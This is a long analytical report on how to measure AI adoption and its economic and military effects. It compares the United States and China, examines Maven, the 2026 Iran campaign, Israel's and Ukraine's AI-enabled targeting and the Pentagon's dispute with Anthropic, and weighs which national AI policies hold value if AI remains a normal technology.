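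The official China Internet Network Information Center counted far more users, 515 million in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. That is at most about 53 per cent of Chinese people aged 15 to 64, and the real share is lower because some users are children or pensioners. The Real-Time Population Survey, which also relies on self-reports, found that about 55 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. China's rate is a little under 60 per cent of the American rate in Microsoft's figures, but it might be close behind in the two surveys. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, because data from Windows computers would tend to miss the many Chinese people who use AI through phone apps.

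### How much they use it

The share of firms using AI is a poor guide to its economic effect because firms differ in how much they use it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but that executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of the American firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

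Hours of use will become a worse measure as agents do more of the work. A programmer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all night. Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, captures the agent's work better. China's National Data Administration said that the country was consuming more than 30 trillion tokens a day by mid-2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. Google alone was processing about 32 trillion a day worldwide. But token counts can overstate use, because many of Google's tokens went into search summaries that users hadn't requested, and a reasoning model can use thousands of tokens on a question that an older model answered in fifty.

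Spending has the opposite problem, because it understates use where AI is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Chinese firms charged a fifth as much for the same work, their AI would be used about half as much as that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue also misses use by firms that download open-weight models and run them on their own servers, because these firms pay no AI company.

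Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people do with its AI, Claude. The September 2025 edition divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. The result was 3.62 for the United States and 0.27 for India, so Americans used Claude about 13 times as much per working-age person as Indians did. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software handed over whole tasks in 77 per cent of cases, far more often than people who chatted with it. These figures are more than a year old and cover only the customers of one expensive product, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

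Governments could get better figures by asking firms directly, as Britain has started to do. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers what share of staff use AI, how often they use it and how much firms spend on it.

### How intensity can reverse a ranking

Suppose many small firms in country A have each bought a chatbot, while fewer firms in country B have adopted AI, but those firms are larger and have redesigned some of their work. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the 25 per cent gain per hour, which is implied by the estimates in Narayanan's World Bank slides.

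| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 40% | 25% |
| Workers employed by those firms | 50% | 45% |
| Share of those workers' hours spent using AI | 4% | 10% |
| Share of all work hours spent using AI | 2% | 4.5% |
| Gain in national output, if AI makes an hour 25% more productive | 0.5% | 1.1% |

We get the share of all hours by multiplying the two rows above it, so for country A it is 50 per cent of 4 per cent, or 2 per cent. Country A is well ahead in the share of firms and slightly ahead in the share of workers, but country B gets more than twice the benefit.

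The order could reverse again if country A's workers used AI for more valuable tasks and gained at least 2.25 times as much from each hour as country B's workers. This is possible, because finding faults in a power grid sooner is worth more than drafting e-mails faster.

The highest estimate of AI's share of American work hours in Narayanan's slides is seven times the lowest, while adoption in Denmark, the EU leader, is only about twice the EU average. A planner comparing rich countries would therefore learn more from a better estimate of hours than from another survey of how many firms use AI.

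### Whether it shows in productivity

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so AI has not visibly sped up productivity growth in the economy as a whole.

We would expect this from the executives' answers. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That is less than half a percentage point a year, which ordinary swings in the economy could easily hide. Measured productivity may also understate the gains while firms are still reorganising, as the J-curve predicts.

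Managers are more positive about profits. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 per cent of respondents credited AI with some improvement in their organisation's operating earnings but, as Benaich notes, this does not show what those earnings would have been without AI.

A planner could look for AI's effect by comparing productivity across industries, which is partly how economists found the effect of computers. Very large American firms in information, professional services and finance are the heaviest users of AI, with usage rates of 50 to 60 per cent. If productivity in those industries does not grow faster than in industries such as construction over the next few years, the case for large gains from AI will be weaker.

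Growth rates are a poor way to compare AI use in the United States and China. Officially, China's output per worker grew 4.9 per cent in 2024, more than twice the recent American rate. But a poorer country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that richer ones have used for years, and little of that growth need involve AI.

### Ding's diffusion deficit

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them, a finding he also presented in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (Ding 2023). Most assessments of China rely on research spending, patents and scientific papers, which measure its capacity to innovate.

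Ding used the Global Innovation Index, a UN agency's annual ranking of about 130 economies based on dozens of indicators. He separated the indicators of how well a country creates new technology from those of how easily technology spreads through it, such as access to information technology and links between universities and firms. China's average rank was about 14th on the innovation indicators and about 47th on the diffusion indicators.

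*Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) compares China's difficulty in spreading new technology through its economy with the Soviet Union's in the 1960s. It adds that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and important industrial software. They also lagged in cloud computing, which many firms need in order to use AI. In 2018, American firms were more than twice as likely as Chinese firms to use it.

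An average rank hides the size of the gaps, so 47th place could mean slightly or far behind the leaders. It also depends on which indicators Ding assigns to diffusion. The most important problem is that the ranks don't adjust for income. China is a middle-income country, and about 47th is better than its income per head would predict. China's diffusion deficit is large mainly because its innovation rank is so high for its income. This problem matters less to Ding's argument about power, since China would still have to spread technology as well as the United States does to match American output per head.

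### The case that China has caught up

Data on robot use are the strongest evidence against Ding's argument. The International Federation of Robotics reported that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world's total, while American factories installed about 34,000. It also reported that in 2023 China had 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 295 in the United States.

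That density depends on a small count of workers. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 per 10,000 workers implies only 37 million manufacturing workers, but China's economic census counts more than 100 million. Using the larger number, the density falls to around 170, well below the American one. Even with the larger workforce, however, China installed about 28 new robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, and the United States about 27. China is much poorer but was adding robots at about the same rate per worker, so Ding's finding looks out of date for robots. But many industrial robots repeat fixed movements without using AI, so counting them mostly measures an older kind of automation.

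The Chinese government also counted more than 30,000 "basic-level" smart factories in 2025, equivalent to roughly 6 per cent of the country's approximately half a million industrial firms large enough to have to report to the statistics bureau. Local officials have reasons to certify as many as they can, especially with AI Plus targets to meet.

Cheap models could matter more. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open-weight models, which any factory or hospital can run without paying an American firm or sending its data abroad. This removes cost and dependence on American firms as barriers to adoption, but not weak management or a shortage of engineers. It also makes adoption harder to measure, because neither payment records nor Microsoft's data would include a model running on a hospital's own server.

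Recorded Future (2025), a security company, concluded in May that it was unclear whether the United States or China was ahead in diffusion, and that China led in many industries when measured by patents. But Ding's distinction between innovation and diffusion puts patents under innovation, so they are weak evidence about diffusion.

Ding's description still seems right for office software and cloud computing, but wrong or at least doubtful for robots. For AI itself, the comparison is unsettled, because the Microsoft figures support Ding, the official Chinese count of users supports his critics, and neither covers firms. A representative survey of Chinese businesses that asked the question the Census Bureau used before October would do more to settle the dispute than any of the figures above.

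### Common errors

- Analysts compare surveys that define adoption differently. Ramp's 55.9 per cent next to Eurostat's 20 per cent would suggest that American firms are almost three times as likely to use AI as European ones, while the Census figure for firms of similar size suggests they are about level.
- A count of users is not a measure of use. As Our World in Data notes, Microsoft's threshold does not concern time spent on AI tools, so a student who asks a chatbot for a recipe can count as much as an engineer who runs agents all day.
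- Many firms report pilots as adoption although, as Horowitz and Kahn noted, few pilots reach production. Asking whether a firm still uses the tool a year later would catch most of the difference.
- A lead on benchmarks is not an economic lead. American companies make the strongest models, yet the United States is only 21st in Microsoft's ranking of users. The reverse mistake is also possible, since the United Arab Emirates tops that ranking with more than 70 per cent and nobody thinks it is the world's leading AI economy.

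## How to judge whether armed forces gain from AI

When AI makes an economy more productive, output per hour eventually rises. Armed forces have no comparable statistic, because most of them rarely fight. Defence ministries publish what they can count, such as contracts, user accounts and targets struck, and planners have to work out how these figures relate to winning.

### A ladder from announcement to advantage

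We can place each military use of AI at one of several ranked levels, each of which needs its own kind of proof. At most levels, people easily mistake weaker evidence for that proof.

| Rung | What proves it | What people mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A strategy, speech or tender | |
| Trial | A named unit, date and task, with the failures | A manufacturer's video |
| Fielded tool | Deliveries or licences on the networks and weapons the force would fight with | The maximum value of a contract |
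| Regular use across units | The share of staff who use it weekly, and for what | The number of accounts ever opened |
| Changed doctrine and organisation | New units, smaller staffs, different training and careers | A new slogan in a doctrine paper |
| Measured effect | Better results on the same task than without the tool, in exercises or combat | The number of targets struck |

The ladder ranks uses of AI, so one armed force can have uses on every rung. Uses can also skip rungs, as when Ukraine's machine-guided drones were hitting targets before most Ukrainian units had them.

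Even a measured effect is not yet an advantage, because a rival may have the same tool next year. So we also need to know whether the gain came from AI, from cheap hardware or from reorganising the work, and how quickly rivals copied it. The main public cases stand roughly as follows:

| Case | Highest rung with public proof | Main source of the gain | Copying by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, American targeting software | Measured effect, in one corps's exercises | Joined-up data and reorganised staff work, helped by AI | Several armed forces use AI in targeting; none has published comparable results |
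| Israeli target-recommendation systems | Regular use in war | AI, plus a wider definition of a target | Hamas could not copy them |
| Ukrainian machine-guided drones | Measured effect, by insiders' estimates | Cheap hardware first, AI second | Russia, in about a year |
| GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot | Regular use by about a sixth of staff | Time saved on paperwork, which nobody has measured | Easy to copy |
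| Chinese drone swarms | Trial | Unknown | Does not apply yet |

### Maven and the Scarlet Dragon exercises

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have computers sort drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The software puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and a person checks them. The user then picks a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, says that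 analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

The best evidence that Maven helps comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of the 18th Airborne Corps, an American formation that deploys at short notice. The exercises began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now take place three times a year, according to the Pentagon. Soldiers practise finding, identifying and choosing targets, first in simulations and finally with live ammunition. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed participants and watched one exercise in June 2023. She reports that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and that many consider the most efficient in American history.

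The comparison is weak evidence of a hundredfold cut in staff. The 2003 cell faced an enemy who moved, hid and shot back. Probasco does not publish the measure of performance. The count of 20 people also excludes the engineers at 21 or more companies who kept revising the software in 90-day cycles. A better test would have the same corps run the same exercise with and without Maven, but nobody has published one.

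It is also unclear how much of the gain came from AI. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while the corps's own analysts managed 84 per cent. Maven did even worse away from the deserts that dominated its training data. The cell shrank nonetheless. Some of the saving must have come from letting software take the first look, but much of the rest probably came from putting the data in one place and removing steps between finding a target and firing at it. Probasco calls Maven "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". She gives much of the credit to General Erik Kurilla, who judged the team more by how efficiently it handled targets than by whether it had finished a given piece of software.

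Use has since spread far beyond one corps. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its licences from 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to give Maven a permanent place in the budget. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Replacing older systems is good evidence of changed organisation, because an armed force that has switched them off can't easily go back.

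Claims about Maven's speed should carry less weight. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credits computer vision with a tenfold gain and large language models with a further fivefold gain, or fiftyfold in total if the two multiply. According to an opinion column in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that one person in 2026 did in two weeks what took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, which was to target a thousand sites. That would cut the labor by a factor of 650 to 1,300. Sankar sells the software, and his estimate is more than ten times the official's, so a planner should not rely on either.

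### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days by the White House's count, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Commanders chose targets using Maven, which incorporated Anthropic's model Claude. The two systems suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

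This proves that Maven was used regularly in a major war, but it is harder to judge whether it had a measurable effect. CSIS describes the more than 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours as ten times what was possible before Maven. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London think tank RUSI, says that the United States has not struck with precision at this rate in its modern history. Yet American-led forces used nearly 20,000 guided munitions against Iraq in about a month in 2003, before Maven existed. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one target can take several munitions and many of those in 2003 supported troops on the ground. Still, the United States seems to have run a kind of campaign it could already run, but with far fewer staff.

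The daily pace suggests the same. The strikes averaged about 340 targets a day and settled at 300 to 500 after three weeks, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. The column in Rudaw relays a claim that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included language models, up from fewer than 100. If that is right, the software could supply at least ten times as many targets as the forces were striking, and aircraft, crews and munitions limited the pace.

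Speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. Suppose a strike takes ten hours, four to find and approve the target and six to prepare and fly the mission. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the strike still takes 6.4 hours, so it is only about 1.6 times faster overall. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, seems to have drawn a similar lesson. At a conference in September he called Maven "magic on the battlefield" but asked whether American supply chains could sustain that kind of fighting for months or years. He said the department was very good at tactical uses of AI and not good at connecting its logistics data with procurement.

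The number of targets struck is also a measure of effort, and it does not show which strikes mattered or how soon Iran repaired the damage. The first day's total includes a primary school in Minab, where more than 170 people died. American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that Sankar told Bloomberg TV people would remember this as the first large operation that AI really drove. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. Iran could not keep American aircraft out of its skies, and would probably have lost the air campaign even to an enemy without AI.

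### Israel's target-recommendation systems

Israel used AI to recommend targets in Gaza before the United States did in Iran. One system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), proposes buildings to strike, and another, Lavender, marks people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in a day.

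Some of that increase may have nothing to do with AI, because any system will find more targets if the definition of a target is broader. According to Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026), Habsora widened the definition to include residential towers, banks and universities, which Israel struck to put pressure on civilians. The article is hostile to Israel and gives no figures, but Israeli reporting describes the same category of target.

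Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender for +972 Magazine (2024), which drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, found that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said a sample check had found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli army denies that it used a list of people to kill and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

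Hamas could not copy these systems, so Israel kept its lead throughout the war. But the fighting lasted two years, until the ceasefire of October 2025, and Hamas still had fighters at the end.

### Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine is a better guide to how long a lead lasts against a capable enemy than the wars of Israel and the United States, because those two countries were fighting much weaker enemies.

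Most Ukrainian attack drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. Russian jammers break the radio link, often in the last few hundred metres before the target, when the drone is flying low. With machine guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen and a small on-board computer keeps the drone on course after the link fails.

Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that ordinary drones hit their targets 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and drones with autonomous guidance 70 to 80 per cent. With guidance, Ukrainian units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her figures come from people close to Ukraine's drone programme rather than from a controlled trial. Guided drones were also rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them and its industry made around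 two million drones, although their share has probably grown since.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of AI from that of cheap hardware. Suppose an anti-tank missile costs $100,000 and hits 90 per cent of the time, a plain drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, and a guidance computer adds $100 to the drone's cost and raises its hit rate to 75 per cent. Each hit then costs about $111,000 with missiles, $3,300 with plain drones and $800 with AI-guided drones. Replacing missiles with plain drones makes a hit more than thirty times cheaper, and adding AI makes it about another four times cheaper. The missile carries a bigger warhead, and a tank may survive several drones, so the true saving from hardware is smaller, though probably still larger than the saving from AI.

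Krejsa and Benich (2026), in *War*, also emphasise hardware. They attribute the overwhelming majority of casualties in Ukraine to cheap battery-powered drones that makers build largely from consumer technology, and they note that the AI software on these drones is often free to download. Horowitz told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody needs ChatGPT to launch a precision weapon. Cheap parts and free software are easy for an enemy to get too, and each side has repeatedly copied or countered the other:

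| Advantage | Answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's satellite-guided Excalibur shells | Russian jamming, which cut their success rate from 70 to 6 per cent | Six weeks |
| Russia's drones on fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect (2024) | Ukrainian drones of the same kind | Under a year |
| Ukraine's machine-guided drones (2024) | Russia's V2U drone, which uses AI to find targets (2025) | About a year |
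| Ukraine's separate branch for drones (2024) | A Russian equivalent (late 2025) | Well over a year |

Daniel Patt, a defence analyst, gave the Excalibur figures to Congress in 2024. Only one of the table's rows, on machine-guided drones, involves AI directly, and four examples from one war can't establish a rule. Still, jamming a weapon took weeks, copying a device took months and copying an organisation took longest, which fits Horowitz's view that armies find reorganisation the hardest part of an innovation.

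A military's lead over its rival might last longer in peacetime than in war. Russian engineers can take apart the Ukrainian drones that crash on their side of the front, and Russian soldiers die when their forces adapt too slowly. A country that only watches its rival's exercises has no wreckage to study and is under less pressure to adapt.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has turned a technical lead into a breakthrough, and Russia captured only about 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. Krejsa and Benich find that Chinese companies dominate the supply of the batteries, motors and electronics that drones need. China may therefore have the more lasting advantage.

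### The Pentagon's strategy and its chatbot

In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) sets out seven "Pace-Setting Projects" with aggressive timelines and "measurable outcomes". According to Air University, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's AI office to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for these projects and report on them at least monthly. These metrics measure how fast tools reach units, and that speed could double without any unit fighting better. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, Kurilla measured how efficiently soldiers handled targets, which is much closer to what a commander wants to know.

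One of the seven projects is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives the department's three million staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the portal covers sensitive but unclassified work, such as planning documents and travel forms.

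Counts of the users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, vary widely. In June, Constantin (2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. In September James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week another official claimed more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures cannot all be right if they count the same thing. Mazol's half a million, about a sixth of the staff, is the most useful because it is the only one that separates heavy users from people who have tried the portal.

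Nobody has published a measure of what the heavy users gain. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official who pays for Claude at home says that 20 minutes with it replaced four hours on government systems, where the chatbot could not read an inbox or connect to other software. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a government can give its staff an excellent model and still lose most of the model's value.

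### The Chinese armed forces

China's doctrine has for several years referred to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is part of every aspect of an operation. Krejsa and Benich date the idea's rise to 2020, when Xi Jinping endorsed it. China's armed forces demonstrated a drone swarm system called Atlas in 2026 and have trained against unmanned naval craft in joint exercises with Russia. The doctrine shows that China intends to use AI throughout its operations, and the Atlas demonstration shows that it has at least tested a drone swarm.

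Procurement records give some sense of how much AI armed forces are buying. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. State arms makers still won many of them, but so did universities and private firms with little history of defence work. Ding and Dafoe consider such links to civilian industry decisive for a general-purpose technology. But an award shows only that an office bought something, and the most sensitive contracts are unlikely to be public.

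Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) surveyed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and found that the experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders would not trust. Horowitz worries that autocratic governments distrust their own soldiers and so have more reason to let AI replace them. Their armed forces might adopt AI faster without using it better.

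China last fought a large war in 1979 and does not publish detailed results of its exercises, so outsiders cannot confidently place its forces above the trial and fielded-tool rungs. Planners should not treat this lack of evidence as proof that China is behind.

### What holds armed forces back

Armed forces have plenty of data, but much of it is in separate systems with separate owners. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources in 2024. Work elsewhere is less advanced. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found restrictive data rules, duplicated work between the services and little awareness of lessons from earlier experiments, according to a 2025 report cited by CSIS. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January memoranda, says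 they include "aggressive data-access mandates".

Armed forces also need computers approved for secret data, a constraint that companies do not face. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, so Mazol wants Congress to pay for government-owned ones, along with portable computing for units at the front. A country can have most of the world's AI compute, as the United States does, and still have too little that its armed forces are allowed to use.

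Procurement rules suit products that don't change. As Cukor says in Probasco's account, "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition." For Maven, the corps set goals instead of fixed requirements, and companies joined or left the project as their software proved useful or not. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a new board that can waive any rule slowing AI delivery, unless Congress wrote the rule into law. The waivers should speed up fielding, though some of those rules presumably exist to catch tools that don't work.

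Managers can also force people to use AI. One official told Vincent that staff may not enter the office with a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once. American commanders face a review by cost officials if their exercises leave AI out, according to RUSI. Rules like these teach skills, but they make usage figures weaker evidence that AI helps, because people who have no choice will use even a tool that doesn't.

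Soldiers who distrust an AI tool ignore it, while those who trust it too much stop checking it, a safety problem known as automation bias. Probasco describes a healthier case from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it, though few units have developers within reach.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

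Palantir brought Claude onto classified networks after a deal with Anthropic in November 2024, and Claude became the only model powering Maven's language features. In contract renegotiations in early 2026, the Pentagon asked for the right to "any lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. At the end of February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Maven was still using Claude as the war with Iran began.

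The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation already under way abroad. Anthropic argues that the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk to punish it for its public criticism. Judge Rita Lin agreed in August and found no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its own model (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

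In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

For a planner, it matters more how hard the model was to replace. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other companies' models and that Maven had moved months earlier. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. In October Sankar said that the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men have reasons to play down the difficulty, and Michael had said in the spring that fitting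 a new model into classified systems took a lot of work. But even on a cautious reading, the Pentagon replaced the language model in its main targeting system within about seven months, during a war.

It could do this because OpenAI, Google and xAI were all American, close to the frontier and willing. A country that depended on one foreign supplier would not have had that choice, and RUSI urges Europeans to discuss their reliance on American companies now. Michael said relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind.

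If several models can do the job in Maven about equally well, the American lead in targeting depends more on the data feeds, the secure networks and the staff who have learned to work with them than on having the best model. A rival whose models are a few months behind the frontier could probably match the American model long before it matched the data, networks and staff.

### Two readings of the evidence

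Some people think that AI is already changing the balance between armed forces. They can cite the 20 people who did the work of 2,000, the thousand targets on the first day in Iran, and Ukraine's survival against a much larger army. Klare reports that American commanders value Maven because it lets them strike again before the enemy can rebuild. On this view, early gains from speed lead to further gains, because an army that loses its radars on the first day loses its aircraft on the second.

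Others think AI has made armed forces more efficient but has not yet decided a war. Israel had every technical advantage in Gaza but still fought for two years. The Pentagon was still dealing with a conflict with Iran in September, months after striking those 13,000 targets. Ukraine and Russia have both adopted each new kind of drone, but the front has hardly moved.

The sceptics' examples are weaker than they seem, because wars can drag on for political reasons however capable the armies are. The optimists' examples all lack a comparison with a similar force without AI. The United States would have dominated Iran's skies without AI, and Ukraine has gained more from cheap drones than from the software on them. The present evidence better fits the view that targeting software makes armed forces more efficient without changing the balance between them. Drones have changed that balance, though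 mostly through hardware that almost anyone can buy.

Efficiency may still shift power between states, though not necessarily towards the leader. Only a very rich country could afford a targeting cell of 2,000 people. If 20 people can do the work, a middle-sized country that can obtain the software, satellite images and precision weapons could run its own.

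## Which policies gain and lose value if AI stays a normal technology

Governments that want an edge in AI choose from much the same list of policies. They can fund research, keep chips from rivals, train people, buy AI for their own offices, build power stations and factories, encourage companies to publish models, or help them sell whole AI systems abroad. The value of each policy depends on whether a short lead at the frontier could decide the competition between states.

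In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) sorts American strategists by what they expect from AI. Sprinters expect AGI soon and would put nearly everything into reaching it first, even if that meant scrapping the next fighter jet. Marathoners expect AI to spread sector by sector, and skeptics fear a bubble. Webster counts Narayanan and Kapoor among the skeptics, although they expect AI's effects to be profound. The assumption that AI is decisive but not transformative fits the marathoners' view, and Webster recommends their approach for now.

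| Instrument | If AGI is near | If AI stays normal |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier research funding | Valuable if it wins months | Modest, because results leak |
| Chip export controls | Very valuable | Useful, but the lost sales matter more |
| Skills and technical education | Too slow | Very valuable |
| Government procurement | Secures the best model for the state | Valuable if agencies change how they work |
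| Energy and manufacturing | Valuable, and speed matters most | Valuable even if AI disappoints |
| Open-weight models | Dangerous, because they give away the lead | Very useful to adopters, less so to the publisher's country |
| Export of national AI systems | Secondary | Valuable if customers stay |

### Research, skills and government purchases

The American government spent $3.3 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, by Webster's count. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five large technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would spend 75 per cent more in 2026. That comes to about $700 billion, so doubling the federal AI research budget would add less than half a per cent to the companies' spending.

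If AGI were near, a crash programme to build it might still make sense, because a government can override planning rules and guard the results from spies. If AI stays normal, rivals learn the results within months, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1. Public money is then better spent on problems that companies neglect, such as checking an AI system's work in a hospital or a power grid.

Technical education, by contrast, gains value if AI stays a normal technology. A student who starts a degree in 2027 graduates around 2031, so sprinters prefer immediate visas for elite researchers. For a competition lasting decades, Ding's findings support broad training, though they show only a correlation.

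*Does Management Matter?* (2013), a randomised experiment by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides better evidence that outsiders can teach firms new methods. They gave some large Indian textile plants five months of free management consulting and compared them with plants that got only a brief assessment. Productivity in the first group rose 17 per cent within a year. Many owners had not known about the recommended practices or had not believed they would help. The sample was small and the experiment did not involve AI, but a government could send similar advisers to firms that have bought chatbots and changed nothing else.

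Governments in rich countries spend roughly an eighth of national income on goods and services, so they can also speed up a technology by buying it. According to John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the US government bought every integrated circuit that American firms produced in 1962 and more than a third of those produced in 1968. Between those years, the average price fell from about $50 to just over $2.

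AI companies have no shortage of customers, so this precedent applies only loosely. Procurement now matters more for changing how the state works and for keeping suppliers replaceable, for instance by requiring that agencies can move their data and switch models. An agency that only buys licences gets little benefit, as the Pentagon official found when his government chatbot could not read his inbox.

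### Energy and manufacturing

Sprinters want huge campuses for training models and whatever power source is quickest to build. Marathoners care more about inference, or running trained models, so they favour smaller data centres near users and better grids. Webster prefers solar power for inference because its output peaks during working hours, when he expects demand to peak too. That argument has weakened since 2025 because AI agents can work through the night.

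Expanding the electricity supply is the policy whose value depends least on who is right about AGI. Factories, cars and heating can use the electricity if AI disappoints, whereas AI chips lose most of their value within several years. But electricity alone does not produce much AI, as China's shortage of advanced chips shows.

Manufacturing has a similar appeal, since the batteries and motors used in AI-powered drones and robots also sell well for products without AI. Webster suggests that the United States work with South Korea, Japan and Taiwan on advanced batteries.

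### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Other rules restrict the machines that make advanced chips and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data.

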